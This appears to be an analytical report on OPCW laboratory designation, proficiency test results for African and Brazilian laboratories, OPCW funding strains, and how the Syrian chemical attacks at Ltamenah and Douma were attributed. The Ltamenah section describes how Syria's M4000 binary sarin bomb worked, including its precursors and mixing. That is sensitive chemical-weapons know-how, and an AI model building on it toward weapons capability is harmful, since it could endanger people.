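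In the OPCW's March 2026 list, Brazil's laboratory keeps its designation with three A's, from the 54th, 56th and 57th tests. It received two of them without analysing samples. It got the A in the 56th for evaluating the other laboratories' answers, and the A in the 57th under the rule that lets some laboratories receive the grade without taking part. The A in the 54th, from 2023, is the latest it could have earned by analysing samples.

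Evaluating a test is still hard work. The Brazilians had to read 23 reports, including those of the Chinese, German and Russian laboratories, and decide whether the data proved each identification. A country that wants to check other people's findings needs much the same skill.

### Algeria's laboratory

In 2014 the forensic institute of Algeria's gendarmerie asked the OPCW for help. OPCW experts assessed the institute's laboratory and drew up an action plan for it, according to the announcement of the laboratory's designation (OPCW, 2024). Algerian chemists took courses in analytical chemistry and test procedures, and some went to VERIFIN on fellowships. In 2023, with EU money, the laboratory formed a partnership with the German armed forces' research institute for protective technologies, which also has a designated laboratory.

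The laboratory got a D in 2021. It entered the next test as an ungraded trial participant and then earned a B and two A's in 2022 and 2023. The OPCW announced its designation on 18 July 2024. Fernando Arias, then Director-General, said there were now designated laboratories on every continent.

Algeria took two more tests. In the 56th it missed only the amidine and got a B. In the 57th it got an F for reporting 2-(N,N-diethylamino)ethanesulfonic acid, which was not in the samples. The eight chemicals in the 55th test included a close relative of that compound and the nerve agent VX (OPCW, 2024). Compounds of this type can form when VX and similar agents break down, so in a real investigation the error might have led investigators to suspect a nerve agent that nobody had used.

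Algeria's laboratory would have fallen below the standard even without the false positive, because it would have received its second B in three tests and the rules allow only one. The false positive mainly made it harder to recover. After the F, the laboratory needed A's in its next three tests to meet the standard again, as Poland's laboratory did after its C, rather than the two it would have needed after a B.

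The OPCW's list of 9 August 2024 had 30 laboratories in 25 states, and Algeria is the only one of those states missing from the March 2026 list. After the 56th test, the Algerian laboratory's latest three grades were two A's and a B, which met the standard, so it was probably still designated in the spring of 2025. The OPCW published the laboratory's F grade on 13 August 2025. The laboratory most likely left the list between then and 23 March 2026, after about 13 months in which it could have received real samples.

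The Director-General did not explain the removal in the March 2026 note. Failing to meet the standard does not by itself explain it, because four laboratories that had also fallen short were still on the list. Unlike those four, Algeria had an F among its latest grades and did not enter the 58th test, differences that may matter.

Its absence has several possible explanations. The OPCW may have withdrawn the designation, or Algeria may have given it up. The laboratory's accreditation may also have lapsed. A laboratory that makes an error must send the Secretariat a report on the cause and the remedy before it can enter the next test, so the Algerian laboratory could not have taken part if it did not send one. The grades are consistent with all of these explanations, and only the OPCW or Algeria could say which is right.

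### The laboratories that have not qualified

The table shows the OPCW's results for the 55th to 58th tests, the last four with published results. It covers Brazil's naval laboratory and the African laboratories that entered at least one of these tests. The figures in brackets are the number of hidden chemicals that each laboratory documented sufficiently, out of the total. "Trial" marks an entry that the OPCW did not grade, and a dash means that the laboratory did not take part.

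| Laboratory | 55th (2024) | 56th (2024–25) | 57th (2025) | 58th (2025–26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria, gendarmerie | – | B (7 of 8) | F (6 of 7) | – |
| Nigeria, NAFDAC | – | D (1 of 8) | C (5 of 7) | B (6 of 7) |
| South Africa, Protechnik | B (7 of 8) | C (5 of 8) | Withdrew | B (6 of 7) |
| Morocco, gendarmerie | – | – | C (4 of 7) | C (5 of 7) |
| Morocco, police | D (0 of 8) | – | – | Trial (7 of 7) |
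| Kenya, Government Chemist | D (1 of 8) | – | – | Trial (3 of 7) |
| Tanzania, Government Chemist | – | – | – | Trial (0 of 7) |
| Brazil, navy | D (3 of 8) | C (6 of 8) | C (4 of 7) | B (6 of 7) |

Nigeria's improvement is the clearest. It rose from a D to a C in the 57th test, when only four of the 11 laboratories that had also taken the 56th improved. Its rise to a B in the 58th is weak evidence by itself, because nearly every laboratory that took both the 57th and 58th tests rose by a grade. The Moroccan police laboratory may have improved even more. It documented none of the chemicals in 2024 and all of them in the 58th test, but that is a single result, and it came in the easier test.

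Kenya's laboratory had the same teachers as Nigeria's but has made much less progress. In March 2024 the OPCW said that both laboratories had shown "significant progress". In the test that began the following month, Kenya's laboratory documented one of eight chemicals. In the 58th test, as a trial participant, it documented three of seven. No Chilean laboratory took part in any of the four tests, although Chileans attended the Spanish courses in 2021 and 2022.

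The OPCW reported in 2023 that five of the six laboratories in the British-funded project had entered a proficiency or competency test and done better than before, but it published no supporting figures. None of the six appears to have gained designation by March 2026. In 2024 the Secretariat described the project's goal as establishing a designated laboratory in Africa. The project has not yet met that goal, because Algeria qualified through a separate programme and then dropped out.

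Three laboratories, those of Nigeria, South Africa and the Brazilian navy, could still qualify fairly soon. Each has a B as its latest grade in the table, so A's in both 2026 tests would give it the required record, though it would also need the right accreditation. The second test was due to start in October, and October results usually come out the following March.

### What holds the laboratories back

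The 19 results in the table cover 141 hidden chemicals. The laboratories reported 82 with sufficient data, reported 32 without it, and failed to report 27. In more than half of the 59 failures, they had identified the right chemical but reported too little data to support it.

This suggests that detecting chemicals is often not the laboratories' main difficulty. In the 56th test, Nigeria reported six of the eight chemicals but could prove only one. A year later it reported all seven and proved six. Much of the improvement was therefore in documentation, which the courses teach and which Brazil's army laboratory also had to fix. Kenya has a more basic difficulty, since it did not report about half the chemicals in either of its tests. Better instruments might help there, although the OPCW's announcements do not list the laboratories' equipment.

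A shortage of reference chemicals could also explain some of the unproven identifications. In the 58th test, the laboratories of Nigeria, South Africa and the Brazilian navy all lost their A grade because they reported the same compound, N-(2-hydroxyethyl)thiomorpholine, without sufficient data. Six other graded laboratories did the same, including those of Italy, Romania and Hungary. Chemists who have neither a pure sample nor a published spectrum for comparison must make the compound themselves, as Brazil's army laboratory can. The published results do not show whether the nine laboratories lacked the reference material or recorded poor data.

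There is less evidence on staff turnover. Two laboratories in Kenya and Nigeria filled 36 course places between 2021 and 2024, but some people probably attended more than once, and the OPCW has not reported how many of them still do this work. Only six chemists from the two countries attended the 2024 course. With teams this small, a few departures could undo several years of training.

Time is the best-documented constraint. Brazil's army laboratory was designated 11 years after its first test, and Algeria's ten years after its request for help. Under the rules, a strong newcomer could earn the necessary grades in about 15 months, so both laboratories spent most of that time becoming good enough to pass. A government that starts now should probably plan for a similar period and for what it will take to stay qualified, since Algeria's laboratory kept its designation for less than two years.

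### What a country gains without designation

A laboratory needs designation only to receive samples from the OPCW. The Convention does not prevent a government from having an undesignated laboratory analyse a duplicate sample kept after an inspection on its own territory. If someone alleged a chemical attack in Nigeria, the government could ask NAFDAC to analyse its duplicates. Judging by the 58th test, NAFDAC would have a good chance of identifying the chemical, though its data might not persuade a sceptical foreign government. Tanzania's laboratory would be much less useful, because it reported six chemicals in that test and could prove none of them.

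When an attack happens in another country, training mainly helps a government read the OPCW's report critically, because its chemists have written similar laboratory reports and had another laboratory evaluate them. This benefit depends on the foreign ministry consulting these chemists, and a test score is not evidence that it does.

The training is probably useful outside chemical weapons work. Most of the African laboratories in the table belong to police forces, food and drug regulators or government chemists, who routinely identify small quantities of drugs, pesticides and poisons. That work uses similar instruments and documentation practices. The OPCW says that laboratories in the designation process also share methods with designated laboratories and collaborate on research, but it has a stake in the programme and has published no measure of these benefits.

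Britain, Germany and the European Union paid for the training, and Finnish, Spanish and German institutes provided it. A government that distrusts European accusations of chemical weapons use might therefore doubt that the programme makes it more independent, but a chemist who learned in Helsinki how to prove an identification can use the same method to show that a European government's evidence is weak. Dependence on European money is a more serious problem, because the courses could end if the donors lost interest.

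### The money behind the training and the missions

Under Article VIII of the Convention, all member states pay dues to the OPCW according to the United Nations' budget scale, adjusted for differences in membership. These dues fund the Secretariat's regular work, including inspections. The United States has the largest share on the UN scale, at 22%.

According to TASS (2026), the Russian state news agency, Director-General Sabrina Dallafior told the Conference on 23 November 2026 that members had failed to pay about €20 million in dues that year, roughly 25% of the budget. She had asked every division of the Secretariat to pause operational activities from 1 December to review plans for 2027, which TASS called a partial suspension of operations. Russia has often been at odds with the OPCW, so TASS may have chosen the gloomier description, but it attributed the figures to a speech that delegates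 from other member states could hear.

Dallafior blamed late payment and, according to the agency, named no country. If the United States had paid nothing, that alone would explain most of the gap, but delays by several smaller payers could add up to the same amount. The Convention gives the OPCW little short-term leverage over late payers, because a member loses its vote only when its arrears reach two full years' dues, and even then the Conference can make exceptions.

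British or German funding for courses is not lost when other governments fail to pay their dues, but the courses need the Secretariat's staff to organise them, and the pause applies to every division. In October 2026 the OPCW invited African member states to apply for a 2027 research fellowship on biological toxins and issued a tentative calendar of proficiency tests for 2027 and 2028, according to the catalogue of the Sussex Harvard Information Bank. Both came before the pause was announced, so the review could change them. Delaying the tests would hurt the laboratories closest to qualifying, because they cannot get the grades they need any other way.

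Voluntary contributions are too small to fill the gap. In early November Denmark announced more than €800,000 for the OPCW, about 4% of the missing amount. Donors also usually tie such money to particular projects, so the Secretariat may not be able to spend it on inspectors' salaries or travel.

Missions depend more directly on members' dues. The Director-General must still open an investigation during a budget review if a member asks for help under Article X, but a shortage of money could limit how many inspectors travel, how long they stay and how many samples they send for analysis. A government with its own laboratory and investigators could partly make up for a smaller OPCW mission on its territory, but Kenya or Tanzania would have to rely on whatever the OPCW could still afford or on evidence from a friendly government.

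## How the findings on Syria were reached and what evidence found since 2024 shows

Syria is where OPCW member states have depended most on others' investigations of chemical attacks. Four bodies have investigated these attacks since 2013, but their investigators often could not reach the sites. Bashar al-Assad's government denied using chemical weapons until rebels overthrew it in December 2024. Inspectors have since found weapons that it never declared, so some earlier conclusions can now be compared with physical evidence.

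### Four bodies and what each could conclude

In 2013 the UN Secretary-General sent a team to Syria under the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström, with experts from the OPCW and the World Health Organization. The team was in Damascus when rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit the Ghouta suburbs on 21 August, and within days it was interviewing survivors and taking samples. Its mandate was to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons. It concluded that someone had, but could not say who. It published the direction some of the rockets had come from, and other governments used this to argue about who had fired them.

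Syria joined the Convention a few weeks later. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, and the declared chemicals left the country for destruction in 2014, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*.

The OPCW created the Fact-Finding Mission that year. The mission could determine whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them, and it investigated accusations from both sides. OPCW (2015) covers 26 incidents, with 432 casualties, that the Assad government had reported. When the mission investigated reports of chlorine attacks in Idlib in the spring of 2015, its inspectors could not visit the sites, according to The Trench's *Investigation of alleged chlorine attacks in the Idlib Governorate (Syria)*.

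The Security Council then set up the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to name those responsible. The mechanism's *Fifth report* (2017) cites Council resolutions 2235 (2015) and 2319 (2016) as its basis. Of the six attacks it attributed, the mechanism held Assad's forces responsible for three with chlorine and for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017, and the Islamic State (ISIL) responsible for two with sulfur mustard. Russia vetoed a further extension, and the mechanism closed in November 2017.

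In June 2018 the OPCW's member states voted to give the task of identifying perpetrators to the Secretariat, which formed the Investigation and Identification Team. The team may examine only those attacks in Syria for which the Fact-Finding Mission has found use or likely use of chemical weapons and the joint mechanism named nobody. In its first report, OPCW (2020), the team interpreted "perpetrators" to include people, groups, companies and governments involved directly or indirectly. It cannot convict anyone, and only the member states can formally rule that a state has broken the Convention.

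By January 2026 the team had issued five reports, which attribute seven attacks:

| Report | Attack | Chemical | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24 March 2017 | Sarin | Syrian air force jet dropped a bomb |
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 25 March 2017 | Chlorine | Syrian air force helicopter dropped a cylinder on a hospital |
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 30 March 2017 | Sarin | Syrian air force jet dropped a bomb |
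| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one cylinder |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force helicopter dropped two cylinders |
| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulfur mustard | ISIL fired the munitions |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one cylinder |

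The list covers only some of the eligible incidents. In June 2019 the team had 33 eligible incidents, and it chose nine according to the number of casualties, the quantity and apparent reliability of the evidence, and the chemical involved. It has made attributions for six of the nine, and the other three took place in April 2014. Kafr Zeita was not eligible in 2019, because the Fact-Finding Mission did not publish its finding of use there until OPCW (2022). An attack without an attribution may have left too little evidence, or the team may never have given it priority.

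Of the 13 attributions by the joint mechanism and the team, seven concern chlorine, three sarin and three sulfur mustard. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical, and laboratories can rarely determine where it came from. In most of these cases, investigators therefore had to identify the user almost entirely from other evidence.

### What "reasonable grounds to believe" means

The team's standard of proof for attributions is "reasonable grounds to believe". This requires enough reliable information, consistent with other information, for an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe that someone was involved. UN commissions of inquiry commonly use the same standard, which the team considers close to "reasonable suspicion".

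The International Criminal Court uses the same phrase, "reasonable grounds to believe", for arrest warrants, but its judges can convict only if they are convinced beyond reasonable doubt. An attribution by the OPCW team is therefore comparable to a decision that there is a case to answer. Governments nonetheless act on it without waiting for a trial. After the report on Kafr Zeita, the European Union said it was ready to consider new measures beyond its existing sanctions on Syrian officials and scientists, according to The Brussels Times' *OPCW implicates Syrian air force as EU condemns chemical weapon attacks*.

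The standard is a minimum, and for Ltamenah the team went further, saying that it could find no other plausible explanation. But the team gives no estimate of probability, so a foreign ministry has to read the evidence to tell whether a case barely meets the standard or is close to certain.

Several sources told the team that only the commander-in-chief could approve chemical attacks, but the team could not trace the orders for the three Ltamenah attacks with enough certainty. It also received information that an elite unit, the Tiger Forces, had been involved in the chlorine attack, but left this out of its conclusions because there was too little corroboration.

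### How the team attributed the sarin attack of 30 March 2017

In March 2017 Ltamenah was a rebel-held town near the front line in Hama province. A rebel offensive had come within five kilometres of the city of Hama, and government forces were counter-attacking. At about 6:00 on 30 March, a munition landed in fields south of the town and affected at least 60 people; no deaths were reported. The Fact-Finding Mission concluded that sarin was "more than likely" the cause, and the team started from this finding.

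Witnesses told investigators that they had heard an aircraft and then several impacts, one of them quieter than the others, with no smell or visible smoke. Victims had pinpoint pupils, shook and produced excessive saliva, which are typical effects of nerve agents. According to reports from the World Meteorological Organization, winds were light and there was a temperature inversion, a layer of warmer air that keeps vapour close to the ground. The crater was too small to have been made by a bomb full of explosive. The team acknowledged that someone could have made a similar crater with a small charge on the ground, so it needed evidence beyond the crater and the witness accounts.

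The remains of the munition were more informative. Syria had developed the M4000, a 350-kilogram chemical bomb with two compartments. The front one held methylphosphonyl difluoride (DF), and the rear one held isopropanol, a common alcohol, mixed with hexamine. Before loading the bomb onto an aircraft, the crew used a paddle inside it to pierce the membrane between the compartments and mix the contents. DF and isopropanol react to form sarin and hydrogen fluoride, an acid that the hexamine absorbs.

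Specialists judged it "more than likely" that seven metal pieces from the site, including a tail fin, two filling plugs and part of a mixing paddle, came from an M4000. They excluded an eighth piece, which probably came from a cluster munition. A forensic institute authenticated a video from the day of the attack that shows two of the pieces without rust. By July the same pieces had corroded, which is good evidence that they had not been there long in March.

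The team then had the insides of the two plugs and the paddle part analysed. All three were very hard to open, and the plugs were still intact, so it was extremely unlikely that anyone had added chemicals afterwards. They contained compounds characteristic of sarin made by Syria's process. The paddle part also contained grease of the kind needed to lubricate its axle.

Investigators then compared this sarin with Syria's own materials, since impurities in DF carry over into the sarin. The OPCW had samples of DF from the stockpile that Syria declared in 2013. Three designated laboratories analysed five of these samples by several techniques, and a designated laboratory, possibly one of these three, ran distillation experiments. A laboratory also made sarin from two of the Syrian samples, which differed in composition, and from its own DF. The chemicals it observed correlated strongly with those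 found at Ltamenah and were also similar to the results from Khan Shaykhun.

According to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks*, the team identified a key chemical linking the Ltamenah sarin to the government's. For Khan Shaykhun, the joint mechanism had relied on hexafluorophosphate, an ion that indicates the maker used hydrogen fluoride to produce the DF. The OPCW lists the names and quantities of the Ltamenah impurities in an annex classified at its highest level. All member states may read the annex under the confidentiality rules, but independent chemists may not.

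The comparison is strong evidence that the DF came from the Syrian programme, but its final step relies on the team's statement that no other state or group was known to have made sarin of this type. The strength of that step depends on how much the team knew about other programmes, including any secret ones.

The team identified the aircraft mainly from flight data. A network of observers who warned people in rebel areas of air raids reported that a Su-22 jet had left Shayrat airbase, about 95 kilometres from the attack site. Other sources reported that it took off at 5:36, was flying north at about 5:50 and was back at the base at 6:03. If it was still near the base at 5:50, it had to average almost 880 kilometres per hour to make the 190-kilometre round trip in 13 minutes. A Su-22 can fly that fast, and the bomb would have fallen a few minutes before 6:00. Only the Syrian air force flew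 this type of aircraft in the area.

Finally, the team tested whether the attack could have been staged. The bomb's fuze appeared to have worked normally on impact, which counted against someone having blown up an empty M4000 on the ground. The M4000s tested at an old range had contained sulfur mustard, not sarin, so rebels were unlikely to have collected the contaminated fragments there. Anyone staging the attack would also have had to place the fragments just as a government jet flew over.

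Member states could have repeated only parts of this work:

| Step | State without a laboratory | State with a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Could consult meteorological records | Same |
| Witnesses | Could look for refugees from Ltamenah, but did not have the team's list | Same |
| Flight times | Could check the arithmetic, but not the underlying data without radar or intelligence of its own | Same |
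| Munition remains | Could show the published photographs to a weapons specialist | Same |
| Chemicals inside the remains | Could read the classified results, if it had a chemist to interpret them | Could assess the results expertly, but had no right to a sample |
| Comparison with Syrian DF | Could read the classified results | Could make small amounts of sarin within the Convention's limits and study the impurities, but had no Syrian DF |

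A laboratory would have helped with only two of the six steps, and even then without the original material. A government with satellites, radar or intercepted communications was better placed to check the aircraft's identity. Russia, whose aircraft flew over the area daily, probably had radar records. The team's published account mentions no Russian records that contradict its conclusion.

In other cases, such as the chlorine attack of 25 March, chemistry can contribute little. Samples from near the hospital contained compounds that chlorine produces, but the team acknowledged that the samples were not conclusive evidence of origin. A medical expert who reviewed the victims' records could not attribute their symptoms to chlorine with high confidence. The attribution depended on witnesses, flight reports, and a cylinder about 38 centimetres wide that fitted a hole of about 60 centimetres in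 the hospital roof. A government with a good weapons specialist and no chemists could have followed most of that argument.

### The objections and the team's replies

Russia and the Assad government objected to both the team's existence and its evidence. United Nations (2020), a letter that appears to come from Russia, complained that Western countries had imposed the team on the OPCW in breach of the Convention and its principle of consensus, and called the conclusions on Ltamenah "entirely predictable". Syria refused to recognise the team and in 2019 denied its coordinator a visa.

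The team replied that Article VIII allows the Conference to decide any matter related to the Convention, and requires the Secretariat to carry out the functions the Conference assigns it. The complaint about consensus is weak, because the treaty provides for a two-thirds vote when consensus fails. Russia's argument from the Verification Annex is stronger, because the Annex requires inspectors to report information on the *origin* of a weapon and does not mention naming who used it. Both arguments are about the team's mandate and do not affect whether the Syrian air force dropped the bombs.

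The objections to the samples, which OPCW staff did not collect, are more serious for a state that has to rely on the result. Two days after the 24 March attack, local people took a soil sample from the crater, and it reached the Fact-Finding Mission in August. An important metal fragment from the same crater arrived in February 2018, almost 11 months after the attack. The mission noted in OPCW (2017) that immediate access to a site gives investigators the best opportunity to collect evidence.

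The team answered that in most wars one of the parties has access to a site before any independent authority can reach it. In a 1997 decision, the Conference also recognised that inspectors may arrive late. The team reconstructed the chain of custody from video, documents and interviews with the people who collected the samples, and a specialised institute confirmed where the videos were filmed. This can make tampering unlikely, but it cannot provide the continuous record that an inspector's seal would have given.

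The team set aside a large metal sheet, also reportedly from the 24 March crater, because it could not fully confirm the sheet's chain of custody or origin. The sheet's measurements also made it less likely to be part of a Syrian chemical bomb. The sheet proves little either way, since other munitions had landed in the area. A critic could still say that the team discarded a piece that did not fit its conclusion, but the team published its reasons for leaving it out.

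The team had to work remotely partly because of the Assad government. The government did not control Ltamenah in March 2017, so it could not have taken inspectors there then. Its forces captured the town in August 2019, two months after the team started work, but it still allowed no visit. The team said it drew no conclusion from this refusal. It had 20 interviews of its own, earlier statements from other witnesses, and help from 16 governments it did not name.

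The government also alleged that rebels and the White Helmets, a rescue organisation in rebel areas, had staged chemical attacks to discredit it. The team asked Syria for evidence of this in December 2019 and received none. It noted that the attack of 24 March had attracted almost no publicity, which would be strange for a propaganda operation. The Fact-Finding Mission heard of the attack only while investigating Khan Shaykhun.

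Some of the team's sources did have an interest in the outcome. The organisations it contacted include the White Helmets and the Syrian Network for Human Rights, which had long accused the government of atrocities. This makes the chemical and munition evidence important, because a biased witness can make up an aircraft sighting but not the impurities inside a closed metal plug.

### What inspectors have found since December 2024

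The new government, led by President Ahmed al-Sharaa, let inspectors into places that Assad had closed to them. Samples they collected in 2025 contained chemicals indicating nerve agents. This is evidence of past work with such agents, but it does not show whether that work took place before or after 2013, when Syria admitted that it had a chemical weapons programme.

Inspectors made a larger discovery in May 2026, which the OPCW disclosed in its monthly update of 26 May, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026). cash.ch's *Zahlreiche Chemiewaffenbestände in Syrien entdeckt* reported that they found munitions resembling those used at Ghouta in 2013 and at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, together with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. The sites were around Hama, Homs and Latakia, former strongholds of Assad's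 government. Fernando Arias, then Director-General, said the discovery confirmed the OPCW's view that Assad's government had withheld information.

Syria's mission to the OPCW has given the most detailed count. It said Syrian teams had found 54 aerial bombs like those used at Ltamenah, 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those used at Ghouta, and ingredients for sarin, according to *بعثة سوريا لدى منظمة الحظر*, an article by the Syrian state news agency SANA. The mission said OPCW inspectors had verified the items before they went into storage. Defence24 reports that Syria amended its declaration three times in June, adding a production facility among other things.

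In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the aerial bombs, the first such operation in Syria since 2014. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reported that the bombs were among those discovered in May and that Syria had declared them before destroying them. They were unfilled, so destroying them removed a means of delivering chemical agents but did not eliminate any sarin. If all 42 were among the 54 bombs that the Syrian mission counted, 12 remained.

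Syria has also handed over a large archive. *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026) reported around 100,000 documents in October. In November the minister for emergencies, Raed al-Saleh, spoke of more than 100,000 *pages*, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), so there may be far fewer documents than the headline suggests.

These discoveries are very strong evidence that Assad's government hid chemical weapons from the OPCW. It had told the OPCW that it had destroyed or used all its M4000 bombs by November 2013, but dozens of bombs of the same kind have since been found in areas it controlled. The OPCW was right to refuse to accept Syria's declaration as complete, a position that member states without inspectors in Syria could not have verified themselves. Defence24 reported that only seven of the 26 problems identified in the declaration since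 2014 had been resolved.

The new evidence is much weaker on particular attacks. It confirms that Syria could still have had M4000s in March 2017, which the team had to infer from fragments. It also undermines the argument that the fragments must have been planted because no such bombs still existed. But an unfilled bomb in a store in 2026 does not establish who flew over Ltamenah on 30 March 2017, and a resemblance between two bombs cannot show that they came from the same batch.

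The discoveries slightly weaken one part of the Ltamenah case. The team had dismissed the possibility that rebels had captured chemical weapons, partly because Syria insisted that its stockpile had always been under its control. Syria concealed part of that stockpile, so its assurance is now less credible. A theft remains unlikely, because the team found no sign of one and the hidden bombs were in government strongholds. For rebels to be responsible, they would also have had to stage an explosion just as a Syrian jet was overhead.

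The new government has its own interest in the outcome. Al-Sharaa came to power at the head of Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, the armed group that led the offensive around Ltamenah in 2017, and al-Saleh used to represent the White Helmets at OPCW meetings. People from the groups that Assad accused of staging attacks are now supplying evidence against him. Their involvement casts little doubt on the bombs, because OPCW inspectors examined them and so many would be difficult to fake. It is a bigger concern for the documents, which investigators will need to authenticate using handwriting, stamps, metadata and comparison with records from elsewhere.

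The report on Kafr Zeita (OPCW, 2026) was the first that the team completed with cooperation from Damascus. The Syrian Network for Human Rights said that the old government had obstructed the team for most of its work (SNHR, 2026). The team again found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force was responsible. Getting the same answer under a friendlier government mildly supports the earlier reports, but it was not an independent check because the team had the same mandate and similar methods.

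Cooperation also left some ambiguity. In March 2026 the Secretariat issued a correction (OPCW, 2026), which added a note to the table of gas cylinder markings that industrial cylinders are made for multiple uses. The note was presumably a warning against treating a manufacturer's mark as evidence of who supplied the weapon.

The archive could resolve more questions than the bombs have. In 2020 the team reported information that on 21 March 2017 senior officers had ordered former members of Syria's chemical weapons unit to prepare items for the defence of Hama. If such an order existed, a copy may have survived, as may storage records or the Shayrat flight log for 30 March. The 18 people Syria had detained by the time of the May discovery, including senior officers and former weapons scientists, might also be able to say who gave the orders. A member state without a laboratory could assess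 a flight log or court transcript if the OPCW or Syria shared it.

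## The dispute over the Douma investigation

Two OPCW inspectors rejected the organisation's conclusions about the attack on Douma, Syria, on 7 April 2018, and internal documents that supported parts of their account later leaked. Most governments had no access to the buildings, the gas cylinders or the internal drafts, so they had to decide which specialists to believe.

### From the attack to the attribution

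Douma is about ten kilometres north-east of Damascus. In April 2018 it was the last rebel-held town in eastern Ghouta, which the government had besieged for five years. Talks between Russia and Jaysh al-Islam, the armed group that held the town, failed on 6 April, and heavy air strikes resumed. The next evening, residents reported a chemical attack on two apartment buildings. In one, a yellow gas cylinder was on the rooftop balcony with its nose in a hole, and people lay dead below. The other was empty, and a similar cylinder lay on a bed in a room with a hole in its ceiling.

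Bellingcat's *The OPCW FFM's Report on the April 7th 2018 Douma Chemical Attack* (2019) reported at least 34 bodies visible in online footage. The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team put the death toll at 43 (OPCW, 2023). Jaysh al-Islam negotiated its surrender a few hours after the attack. Syria and Russia said that rebels and the White Helmets had staged the incident. On 14 April, the United States, Britain and France bombed two Syrian sites in response to the attack.

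According to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack*, OPCW inspectors could not visit the two buildings until about two weeks after the attack. On 21 April they entered the one where people had died, and on 25 April they entered the other, which was empty. By then government forces held the town and Russian military police guarded both sites. Somebody had turned the rooftop cylinder and removed most of the metal frame, or cradle, fitted to it.

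| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2018 | The Fact-Finding Mission consults toxicologists and its staff draft a report |
| July 2018 | The mission publishes an interim report |
| March 2019 | The mission publishes its final report |
| May 2019 | An internal engineering assessment leaks |
| Late 2019 | WikiLeaks publishes internal emails and other documents |
| February 2020 | The Director-General publishes the results of an inquiry into the leaks |
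| June 2021 | An air strike destroys both cylinders, according to Syria |
| January 2023 | The Investigation and Identification Team attributes the attack to the Syrian air force |

The OPCW's published conclusions became firmer over time. According to Al-Bab (2019), the interim report found no evidence of nerve agents and described possible evidence of chlorine. In the final report, forwarded to the UN Security Council with the *Letter dated 4 March 2019 from the Secretary-General* (2019), the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. It said the chemical was probably chlorine gas and that two cylinders were a "possible" source. In 2023 the OPCW concluded that the chlorine had come from the cylinders and that at least one Syrian helicopter had dropped them.

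### How the cylinders came to rest

Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector, wrote the leaked engineering assessment. *In Tell-All Book, OPCW Whistleblower Reveals Deep Corruption and U.S. Manipulation*, Justin K.P.'s sympathetic review of Henderson's later book, identifies him as "Inspector A". Henderson thought it more probable that someone had placed both cylinders by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them.

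Henderson simulated drops of the rooftop cylinder from at least 500 metres, and the results indicated that it should have gone right through the balcony floor. Because the real cylinder had not, he inferred that someone had laid it over an existing hole. The team replied that this result ruled out only a drop from 500 metres or more, and that he had not justified that minimum. Its experts calculated that an impact at 55 metres per second, with the nose tilted down, would make a similar hole, and that a fall of about 175 metres would produce that speed. This is close to the 59 metres per second that an object would reach after falling 175 metres without air resistance. After falling 500 metres, it would reach 99 metres per second.

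Russia argued that the drop would have been higher, because Syrian helicopters did not fly below 2,000 metres over settlements to avoid ground fire. When investigating Ltamenah, the team had itself suggested that helicopters would reduce this risk by flying at about 4,000 metres in daylight, but it answered that the Douma flights took place after sunset. The sun set at 18:59 and the attack took place between 19:10 and 19:40, so it may still have been dusk. A low flight was possible, but neither Syria nor Russia gave the team official flight data that could have confirmed it.

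In the bedroom, Henderson could not establish how the cylinder had passed through the hole with its valve intact, or how it had reached the bed. The hole was 166 centimetres long. The team estimated that the cylinder and cradle measured 167.5 centimetres before impact but about 150 after the fins had bent, which largely explains how they could have fit through. How the cylinder reached the bed is less certain. The team's experts thought it could have struck the floor, bounced and rotated, but they showed only that this was possible.

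The physical damage is better evidence against manual placement. Marks on the rooftop cylinder matched a metal mesh on the balcony, and the steel bars in the concrete had bent inwards. When specialists dropped a replica 16 metres, roughly the height difference between the empty building and its tallest neighbour, it did not break through a copy of the roof. The team also argued that people would have struggled to carry a 297-kilogram assembly upstairs during heavy shelling. But that weight assumes a full tank, so anyone staging the scene with empty cylinders would have carried much less.

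The team's trajectory expert ran almost 80,000 simulations. In one pair of simulations, changing the angle at which the cylinder left the helicopter from 101 to 105 degrees turned a flat landing into a nose-first one. Similar drops could therefore have produced different impacts, but such a sensitive model cannot by itself prove that they did. The mission had also commissioned three expert reports, all of which concluded that the rooftop cylinder had made the hole beneath it. The OPCW has not published them, so outsiders can read Henderson's assessment but only summaries of the three reports.

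The team relied on witnesses, flight observers and satellite images to identify the aircraft. Observers reported five Mi-8/17 helicopters taking off from Dumayr airbase, 32 kilometres away, and at least five circling Douma during the attack. Only the Syrian and Russian air forces controlled the airspace, but both flew Mi-8/17s. The team attributed the attack to Syria partly because it had received no conclusive information that anyone else was flying these helicopters and because Syrian helicopters had dropped similar cylinders elsewhere. It also believed that seven of these helicopters were at Dumayr under the command of the Tiger Forces. The evidence for a helicopter drop is therefore stronger than the evidence that the helicopter was Syrian rather than Russian, although the team had no evidence of a Russian drop.

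### Chlorine gas or bleach

Chlorine gas reacts with its surroundings within hours. The National (2019) wrote that the interim investigation had found "traces of chlorine", but after two weeks chemists could find only compounds chlorine had formed with materials such as wood, concrete and fabric. Household bleach can form some of the same compounds.

In a June 2018 email that WikiLeaks later published, a member of the mission objected that most of these compounds were present only in parts per billion. Small quantities are weak evidence against a chlorine attack, because the amount formed depends on what the wood or concrete contained, and the samples were at least two weeks old. But the team published no concentrations of these compounds in its 2023 chemistry section, so outside chemists cannot assess the objection directly.

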